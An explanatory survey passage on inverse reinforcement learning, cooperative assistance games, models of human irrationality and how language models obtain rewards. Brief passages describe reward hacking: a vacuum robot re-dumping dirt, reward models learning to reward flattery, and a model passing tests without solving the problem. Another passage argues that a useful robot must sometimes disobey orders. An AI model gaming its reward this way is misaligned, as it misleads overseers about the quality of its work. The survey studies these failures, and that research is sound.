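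*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that errors grow at most quadratically when states and actions are discrete, but can grow exponentially in continuous control. If a robot's hand is 1 millimeter off and each step increases the error by 10%, the hand is about 12 centimeters off after 50 steps. Changing only how the policy learns from the same demonstrations can't rule out exponential growth.

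The paper therefore studies two other remedies. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time instead of choosing each one separately. The other is to collect demonstrations that include some exploration, so the learner also sees what to do away from the expert's usual path. Pomerleau had asked for much the same thing in 1989.

A learner with a reward function and a planner can work out what to do in any state, including one the expert never visited. It can still choose the wrong action if the inferred reward or the environment model is inaccurate there.

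### The price of planning

Inferring a reward function takes a lot of computation because the learner has to run a planner in every round. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, with a discount factor of 0.99, value iteration takes about 460 sweeps to reduce its error by a factor of 100. That is about 30 million evaluations of a square and an action per round. The simplest copying method only has to look up what the expert did.

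*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that copying the expert is ordinary supervised learning, which is computationally efficient, while inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the learner can interact with the environment to train on the inferred reward. Such training may be quick and safe in a simulator, but a physical robot needs time for each attempt and may break something.

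Route planning is better suited to inference because a road map already shows where each turn leads. A Google Maps route model has 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million trips, and Rawat and Rust describe it as the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of. Its recommendations improved a measure of global route quality by 16 to 24%.

### What robots use now

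Most robots that learn to handle objects from demonstrations still copy the demonstrator's actions. *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes this method, behavioral cloning, as the most widely adopted kind of imitation learning in the field, and says that larger collections of demonstrations help the policies generalize. But these policies typically need more training during deployment to keep working in changing surroundings. In one approach, a person takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the corrections become new training data. This deals with compounding errors without inferring a reward, but it takes a good deal of human effort.

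A robot can also correct some errors by looking again after each movement, but *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) warns that this doesn't guarantee that the demonstrations cover every unfamiliar situation. If none of them included a cup lying on its side, the robot may get a clear image of one and still be unable to pick it up.

Copying has another problem when experts do the same task in different ways. Suppose half steer 20 degrees left around an obstacle and half steer 20 degrees right. A policy that learns the average steers straight into the obstacle. Newer *generative* policies learn the whole distribution of actions, so they can pick one side or the other. A learner with an inferred reward can also avoid the problem, because its planner compares complete routes instead of averaging them.

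*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, cites a comparison of six methods for learning from recorded data, tested on five simulated and three real manipulation tasks. The comparison didn't include inverse reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether a robot should infer a reward from demonstrations or copy the demonstrated behavior. The survey also reports that human demonstrations can be enough to solve tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the comparison could not. The failure of those methods is a problem for reward inference too, because a robot that infers the right reward still has to find behavior that scores well on it.

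The survey adds that error on held-out demonstrations is not a sufficient test of a policy. A policy can predict the expert's next action well and still fail the task when its errors accumulate, so researchers also have to run it on the whole task.

### Demonstrations for language models

Developers of language models also use expert demonstrations. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they train a model to give a higher probability to each successive *token* (a word or part of a word) in answers written by an expert. This is behavioral cloning, where the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. Developers don't need to learn a model of the environment, because choosing a token just adds it to the end of the text.

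*Beyond Imitation* (2025) argues that this kind of copying is equivalent, under standard assumptions, to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The softmax formula shows how the two can coincide. With $\sigma = 1$ and no discounting, a model that chooses token $a$ after text $s$, and so reaches text $s'$, satisfies

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s, a) - V(s) = r(s, a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

Fine-tuning trains the left-hand side. The right-hand side is a reward plus a potential-based bonus, with the value function as the potential. Anyone who has copied the expert's probabilities therefore already has a reward that explains them.

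This reward has the same weakness as the alternative reward in the two-state world, which only restated the old policy, but it can still be useful for further training. *Beyond Imitation* adds a reinforcement learning step in which the model gets a reward for each token, measured against a baseline. The model trains on its own text, including the awkward positions its earlier choices lead to, whereas fine-tuning uses only the expert's text. But in those positions the reward comes from the copied model's own probabilities, so it is only as good as those probabilities are outside the demonstrations.

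*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) infers a separate reward instead. The method describes each response by a small set of features, much as Abbeel and Ng described each moment of driving. It trains a simple classifier to tell the experts' responses from the model's own, and uses the classifier as the reward. The paper reports improvements both for a model without prior supervised fine-tuning and for one with it. The first result suggests that an inferred reward can teach a model some of what it would learn by copying, and the second that the demonstrations contain useful information that copying missed.

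An improvement after fine-tuning might come partly from the extra training. Wiliński and colleagues also use the reward for *reranking*, which avoids this doubt. The model writes several responses and the reward selects one. The model doesn't change, so any improvement has to come from the selection.

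## Learning human values from imperfect behavior

The three reasons reported for the 1998 proposal were explaining an animal's behavior, describing a task and learning from an expert. All three concern an agent with a fairly narrow job, and none was to give machines human values. In the 2010s, researchers began to propose inverse reinforcement learning as a way for machines to learn what people want in general and act on it. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans name Russell as the most notable advocate of this use. They add that it would eventually have to work for machines much more powerful than any human.

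The new use arose because rewards have long been difficult to write by hand. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot maximizes its reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. This error would do little harm in a home, but Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such errors become more serious as machines improve, because a more capable machine is better at exploiting the gap between the stated goal and the intended one, and people are more likely to use it where it can do harm.

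Designers leave much out of a reward function because it seems too obvious to state. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives the example of a car rewarded for parallel parking, which may park perfectly and still box in the cars on either side. The paper treats a person's reward as the sum of a known part, specific to the task, and an unknown part, such as courtesy and safety, that the person brings to every task. The machine has to infer the unknown part.

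This use also makes the accuracy of the inferred weights more important. Abbeel and Ng's simulated car could drive like its demonstrator even if the weights were wrong, but a machine meant to serve people in situations nobody has demonstrated needs weights that reflect what they actually want.

### One reward, two players

The simplest plan is for a robot to watch a person, infer the person's reward function and optimize it. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues point out two flaws.

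The first is that the robot would adopt the person's desires as its own. If someone heads for the kitchen every morning because they want coffee, a robot that copied this reward would want coffee too, when it should want the person to have coffee.

The plan's other flaw is that the robot only watches someone who acts as if it weren't there. Someone making coffee efficiently doesn't show where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot boils dry. A teacher would show these things, and a good student would ask about them.

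Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe the situation as a game between a human and a robot, called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). At each step, both players see the state of the world and choose an action. Both then receive the same reward:

$$R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$$

Here $a_H$ is the human's action, $a_R$ is the robot's action, and $\theta$ stands for the human's preferences, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of $\theta$ and updates these probabilities as it watches. It always aims to maximize the human's reward, but its estimate of what that requires changes. As *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains, the game is "cooperative" because the human has an incentive to act informatively so that the robot becomes more helpful.

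### Why a teacher acts differently

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this incentive with a game about office supplies. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and each staple is worth $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The human moves first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the human likes staples very slightly more. Someone working alone would make two staples. If the robot expects the human to act that way, the two plausible demonstrations have these results:

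| Human makes | Worth | Robot's average estimate of $\theta$ | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

If the human makes two staples, the robot can infer only that $\theta$ is below 0.5, so it overestimates how much the human prefers staples. The human gives up 0.02 now by making one of each but gains 4.1 later. By the same calculation, the human should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A person acting alone would have a reason to do so only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5.

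This is an example of the paper's main result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in some games, if a robot assumes it is watching an expert act optimally, the human's best response is to do something else. An experienced user therefore has a reason not to behave as inverse reinforcement learning assumes.

They tested the effect on a simulated grid. The human steered for the first half of the run while the robot watched, and then the robot took over. The robot inferred the reward with the maximum entropy method. One simulated human, the expert, went for the highest reward. The other, the teacher, chose a path that balanced collecting reward against matching the feature totals that the true preferences would produce on average. In one example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teacher visited both good areas.

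The table gives averages over 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences (lower is better):

| Demonstration | Reward lost, 3 features | Reward lost, 10 features | Squared error in weights, 3 features | Squared error in weights, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 11.3 | 16.1 | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| Teaching | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 13.3 |

With 10 features, teaching barely improved the estimated weights but still prevented most of the loss. No people took part, so the experiment shows how much a good teacher could help rather than how people teach.

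### Solving the game

A game in which two players have private information is usually extremely hard to solve. CIRL is easier because the human's only private information is $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that CIRL reduces to a partially observable MDP with a single decision-maker. The MDP's hidden state combines the state of the world with $\theta$, so 100 world states and 10 possible values of $\theta$ give 1,000 hidden states. The robot can also discard the history of the game if it keeps its current probabilities for $\theta$.

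But this single decision-maker has to choose what the human would do for every possible $\theta$. With five actions and 10 values of $\theta$, there are $5^{10}$ such plans, or nearly 10 million, at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by relying on the human having full information. The method also works for some humans who aren't perfectly rational. In the larger problems it made solvable, the human taught, the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching, and the human got more reward as a result.

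These solutions assume that the two players have agreed on how to act, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge may not be feasible. Hadfield-Menell's 2021 thesis, which treats CIRL as the simplest of a family of *assistance games*, shows what can go wrong without an agreement. In one of these games, the robot helps a human who is still learning which of several slot machines pays best. The human can choose machines purely to tell the robot, in code, what the payouts so far suggest. If the robot knows the code, the pair can learn as fast as possible, but if it decodes the choices differently, they can do arbitrarily badly.

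The thesis also considers a robot that receives orders. If it always obeys, it can never do better than the human's judgment, so a useful robot must sometimes disobey. But if its model of the human's preferences omits something the human cares about, it may keep making mistakes no matter how many orders it receives.

### Do people follow Bellman's principle?

A robot in any of these games still has to assume something about how people choose. In the 1994 manuscript that Russell cited, Rust asked whether people follow Bellman's principle. The principle is that the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal when the time comes to carry it out. Someone who follows it may change plans after learning something new, but never just because time has passed.

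Most later methods don't require people to be perfect. They use the softmax formula, which researchers call *noisy rationality* or *Boltzmann rationality* in this context. Under this model, people usually choose the better action, and they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

Suppose a driver can take either of two roads to work, and the highway is 2 minutes faster. If time is all that matters and $\sigma$ is 1 minute, the driver should take the back road on about 12% of days:

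$$P(\text{back road}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2}} \approx 0.12$$

If a driver takes a slower back road one day in ten, an observer can attribute that choice to chance and still infer that the driver wants to save time.

But suppose the driver doesn't know the highway is open and takes the back road on nine days out of ten. The observer doesn't know that the driver is unaware of this. If only time mattered to the driver, the probability of making at least nine such mistakes in ten days would be about one in 23 million, so random error is a poor explanation. For the back road to be 90% likely, it must be better for the driver by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 minutes. Since it takes two minutes longer than the highway, the observer concludes that something about it, perhaps the scenery, is worth 4.2 minutes of extra driving.

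Random mistakes average out over many observations, but the same mistake made repeatedly looks like a preference. Watching the driver for a year would only make the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion that the driver likes the scenery.

### The paper that Alice keeps putting off

Steinhardt and Evans list three things an observer can get wrong about a person: what the person can do, what they know, and what long-term plans they have. For example, if someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk.

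Their most detailed example is about procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it is tedious, and finishing early is slightly better than finishing late. She relaxes for eight days and writes it on the last day.

A rational agent would write the paper on the first day or not at all, but people who care about a task often leave it until the deadline. One explanation is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward $D$ days away counts as its value divided by $1 + kD$. This penalizes the first day of delay much more than later ones. Suppose, for illustration, that $k$ is 2, the work costs Alice 1, and the finished paper is worth 6 to her, two days after she does the work. Each morning she compares:

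- writing today: $-1 + 6/5 = 0.2$
- writing tomorrow: $-1/3 + 6/7 \approx 0.52$

Every day until the last, Alice prefers to write the paper the next day. On the last day she can no longer put it off, and she still prefers writing it to not writing it at all. She violates Bellman's principle each morning when she abandons the previous day's plan, although she values the paper six times as much as she dislikes the work of writing it.

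Steinhardt and Evans ran two inference methods on a version of this problem. The first assumed that Alice was noisily rational. After she had relaxed for six days, it assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort of writing it. When she finally wrote the paper, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the method now treated her whole record as noise. The second method allowed for hyperbolic discounting and inferred its strength along with the reward. It never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

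The most direct way to address misspecification is to find out how people err and include those mistakes in the model. Evans and colleagues have done this for discounting, and Skalse and Abate describe similar work by Singh and colleagues on people's attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate also report that Chan and colleagues tried many models from behavioral psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but these errors shrink as the model improves.

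The drawback is that somebody has to think of each bias in advance. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who keeps forgetting passwords. An observer whose model doesn't include forgetting might infer that the person enjoys resetting them.

A model of a person's values can predict their behavior well and still be wrong. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A method that infers that the person loves boring tasks predicts their behavior correctly 99% of the time. A method that identifies the goal but gets some details of the plan wrong may score lower, so a researcher who compared only the scores could choose the wrong explanation.

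### Preferences and irrationality

A machine might try to learn a person's biases from the same behavior as the reward, instead of relying on a list of biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone isn't enough to distinguish the biases from the reward.

They split a person into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knows the person's complete policy $\pi$ learns only that

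$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any reward function at all, some planner satisfies this equation. In the two-state world, where the agent moves from A and stays in B, the possible explanations include:

| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| To be in B | Always takes the best action |
| To be in A | Always takes the worst action |
| Nothing | Presses these buttons whatever the reward |
| To press these buttons | Takes whatever pays most immediately |

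Observing the agent in more environments helped with the ambiguities caused by reward shaping, but it doesn't help here. After the swap in wiring, the agent presses "stay" in A and "move" in B. An agent that wants B and plans perfectly would do this, but so would an agent that wants A and always does the worst thing.

Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that Occam's razor doesn't help choose between the explanations, even though most people would reject the second as absurdly complicated. Scientists often use this rule to choose the simplest theory that fits the data.

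One measure of an explanation's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The program for "wants the opposite of A and always does the worst thing" is only slightly longer than the one for "wants A and always does the best thing", since it differs only by reversing two signs. Any explanation can be reversed this way with little added length, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

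Simplicity may even favor the empty explanations. Any explanation that fits has to generate the person's policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy itself. The explanation that the person wants nothing and just follows this policy is barely longer than that. A realistic explanation has to include much more detail. For example, people will pay more for an item if they have just seen a large number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true planner would have to specify the strength of the effect in each case.

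Some parts of this argument are more secure than others. It is trivial to prove that for every reward function, some planner fits the observed behavior. The results about simplicity depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, and support this mostly with evidence that people disagree about what is rational.

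If the machine chooses wrongly, it could do severe harm. A household robot that got both the planner and the reward backwards would correctly predict everything its owner does and then work against the owner's wishes.

### Assumptions about how people err

Armstrong and Mindermann propose addressing the problem by giving machines a small set of *normative assumptions* about what people want and how they go wrong. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often agree. They can't have learned to do this from behavior alone, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

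Even a weak assumption can rule out the worst errors. If we assume that people do better than chance at getting what they want, then an agent that ends up in B nearly every time doesn't want A. Few people would dispute this assumption, though we couldn't infer it from the agent's behavior.

Armstrong and Mindermann also show that information about how an agent decides can help. In one example, Alice holds a strong poker hand, and her opponent, Bob, is betting with great confidence. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him. If she calls his bet, either she wants the money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she wants to lose and has judged from Bob's confidence that she will. A researcher who could inspect her decision procedure could tell which she wanted by seeing which information it used. But the researcher would have to correctly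 identify what the procedure's parts represent, which is much harder with a brain than with a labeled program.

Learning biases and rewards together can work to some extent if it starts from such assumptions. In one attempt, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try, the learner starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who errs systematically. A related approach is to learn the biases first and the rewards afterward. Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019 and, according to Skalse and Abate, concluded that it has significant practical difficulties.

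### How wrong the assumptions can be

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the three standard models. They asked when an observer who has unlimited data but assumes the wrong model would still infer a good enough reward. The table gives two standards for a good enough reward. The first requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and the second requires it to rank *all* policies in the same order.

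| Observer assumes | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | Tolerates no error | Not guaranteed even if the model is right |
| Noisy rationality | Holds if the person takes the best action most often and every action sometimes | Holds if only $\sigma$ is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | Holds in some cases, with no simple description | Holds if only the weight on entropy is wrong |

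Noisy rationality is therefore the safest of the three. Suppose a driver makes every kind of mistake 10% of the time, including missing turns and running red lights. The softmax formula wrongly implies that more serious mistakes are rarer, but the observer still correctly infers that the driver wants to avoid both mistakes.

The inference fails the stricter standard because, with $\sigma = 1$, the observer would conclude that both mistakes reduce the driver's reward by the same amount, about 2.2. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) point out that machines in complex environments often can't find an optimal policy. A car limited to an imperfect policy needs a reward function that distinguishes worse imperfections from milder ones.

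Alice fails even the first standard because her most common action, relaxing, wasn't the best one. The driver who didn't know about the highway fails for the same reason.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate found the result about discounting surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily. There are exceptions if the observer already knows a lot about the reward. For instance, if only one transition in the environment carries a reward, the discount factor does not affect which policy is best, so an error in it does no harm.

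These results treat any difference in the optimal policies as a failure, however slight. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), the same researchers instead measured the size of the error. They could not simply use the numerical difference between two reward functions, because a large difference may not affect behavior and a tiny one may reverse it. For example, changing the reward in B from 1 to 1,000 leads to the same behavior, but changing it from 0.001 to −0.001 leads to the opposite behavior. Their measure first removes differences of scale and shaping. It is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in exactly the opposite order.

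They conclude that even very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. The two-state world suggests how this can happen. Suppose an agent chooses so erratically that it picks the action leading to B only 51% of the time in either state. If a faulty camera records this as 49%, the observer infers that the agent prefers A, and the error goes from 0 to 1. A machine that then acted on the inferred reward without noise would take the agent to A every time.

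This is a worst case. If the agent had chosen B 95% of the time, the same faulty camera would have made almost no difference. Chan and colleagues found that better models give smaller errors, which suggests that improving the models is worthwhile but doesn't guarantee it.

### Asking for more evidence

An observer can also collect more informative data by choosing the tasks, as the machine does in work by Amin and colleagues. In each task, the person can stay in a state or leave for a reference state worth 0. The machine adds a known bonus or penalty to the first state and observes the person's choice.

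Suppose the state is worth 0.3 to the person, and the machine knows only that its value is between −1 and 1:

1. With no bonus, the person stays, so the value is at least 0.
2. With a penalty of 0.5, the person leaves, so the value is at most 0.5.
3. With a penalty of 0.25, the person stays, so the value is at least 0.25.

Each task halves the range, so ten tasks reduce it to about 0.002. The machine can halve the ranges for every state at once. If it can't choose the tasks, it can still limit how many times it acts badly enough to need correcting. With $d$ states or features, that number grows at most roughly with $d^2$.

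However, the method assumes that the person acts optimally. Someone who always took the worse option would leave in the first task, leave again when the machine added a bonus of 0.5, and keep leaving as the bonus rose toward 1. The machine would become more and more certain that the state was worth −1. More data of this kind reduces uncertainty about the reward only if the assumption about the planner is right.

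What people say is also evidence of what they want. On the third day of relaxing, Alice could tell the machine that she would rather have a finished paper than a free week. That would settle which she preferred, which the machine couldn't determine by watching her for eight days.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because talking is also behavior. Inferring Alice's preferences from her answer requires assuming that she is sincere and knows what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. But assuming that people's considered answers usually reflect their preferences is easier to defend than assuming that everything they do is nearly optimal.

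### How language models get their rewards

Steinhardt and Evans noted that one attraction of inverse reinforcement learning was the amount of data available, including videos, history books and logs from social media. They expected this data to be hard to use because most of it doesn't record separate states and actions.

In 2025 and 2026, developers of large language models mostly get their rewards from data made for the purpose. One main source is comparisons. A person, or another language model following written guidelines, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers then train a *reward model* that gives each answer a score $r$, so that the scores predict the choices:

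$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

This is the softmax formula again, with two options. If three out of four raters prefer answer A, its score should be higher than the other answer's by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with high scores.

Comparisons avoid some difficulties of learning from people's actions. Raters judge finished answers, so the developers don't need to know the raters' discount factors or what they believe each action will lead to. But the formula still treats raters' mistakes as random. If raters consistently prefer longer answers, or answers that flatter them, the reward model learns to reward length or flattery, just as the observer of the driver learned to reward scenery. The scores are also still ambiguous, since adding 5 to the score of every answer to the same prompt doesn't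 change the predicted choices.

The other main source is graded outcomes. The language model gets a reward when a program confirms that its answer to a math problem is correct or that its code passes the tests. For work that a program can't check, another language model may grade the answer against a written list of criteria. Like the designer of the vacuum robot, the developers specify the reward themselves instead of inferring anyone's preferences from behavior, and they face the same risk. A model that finds a way to pass the tests without solving the problem gets the full reward.
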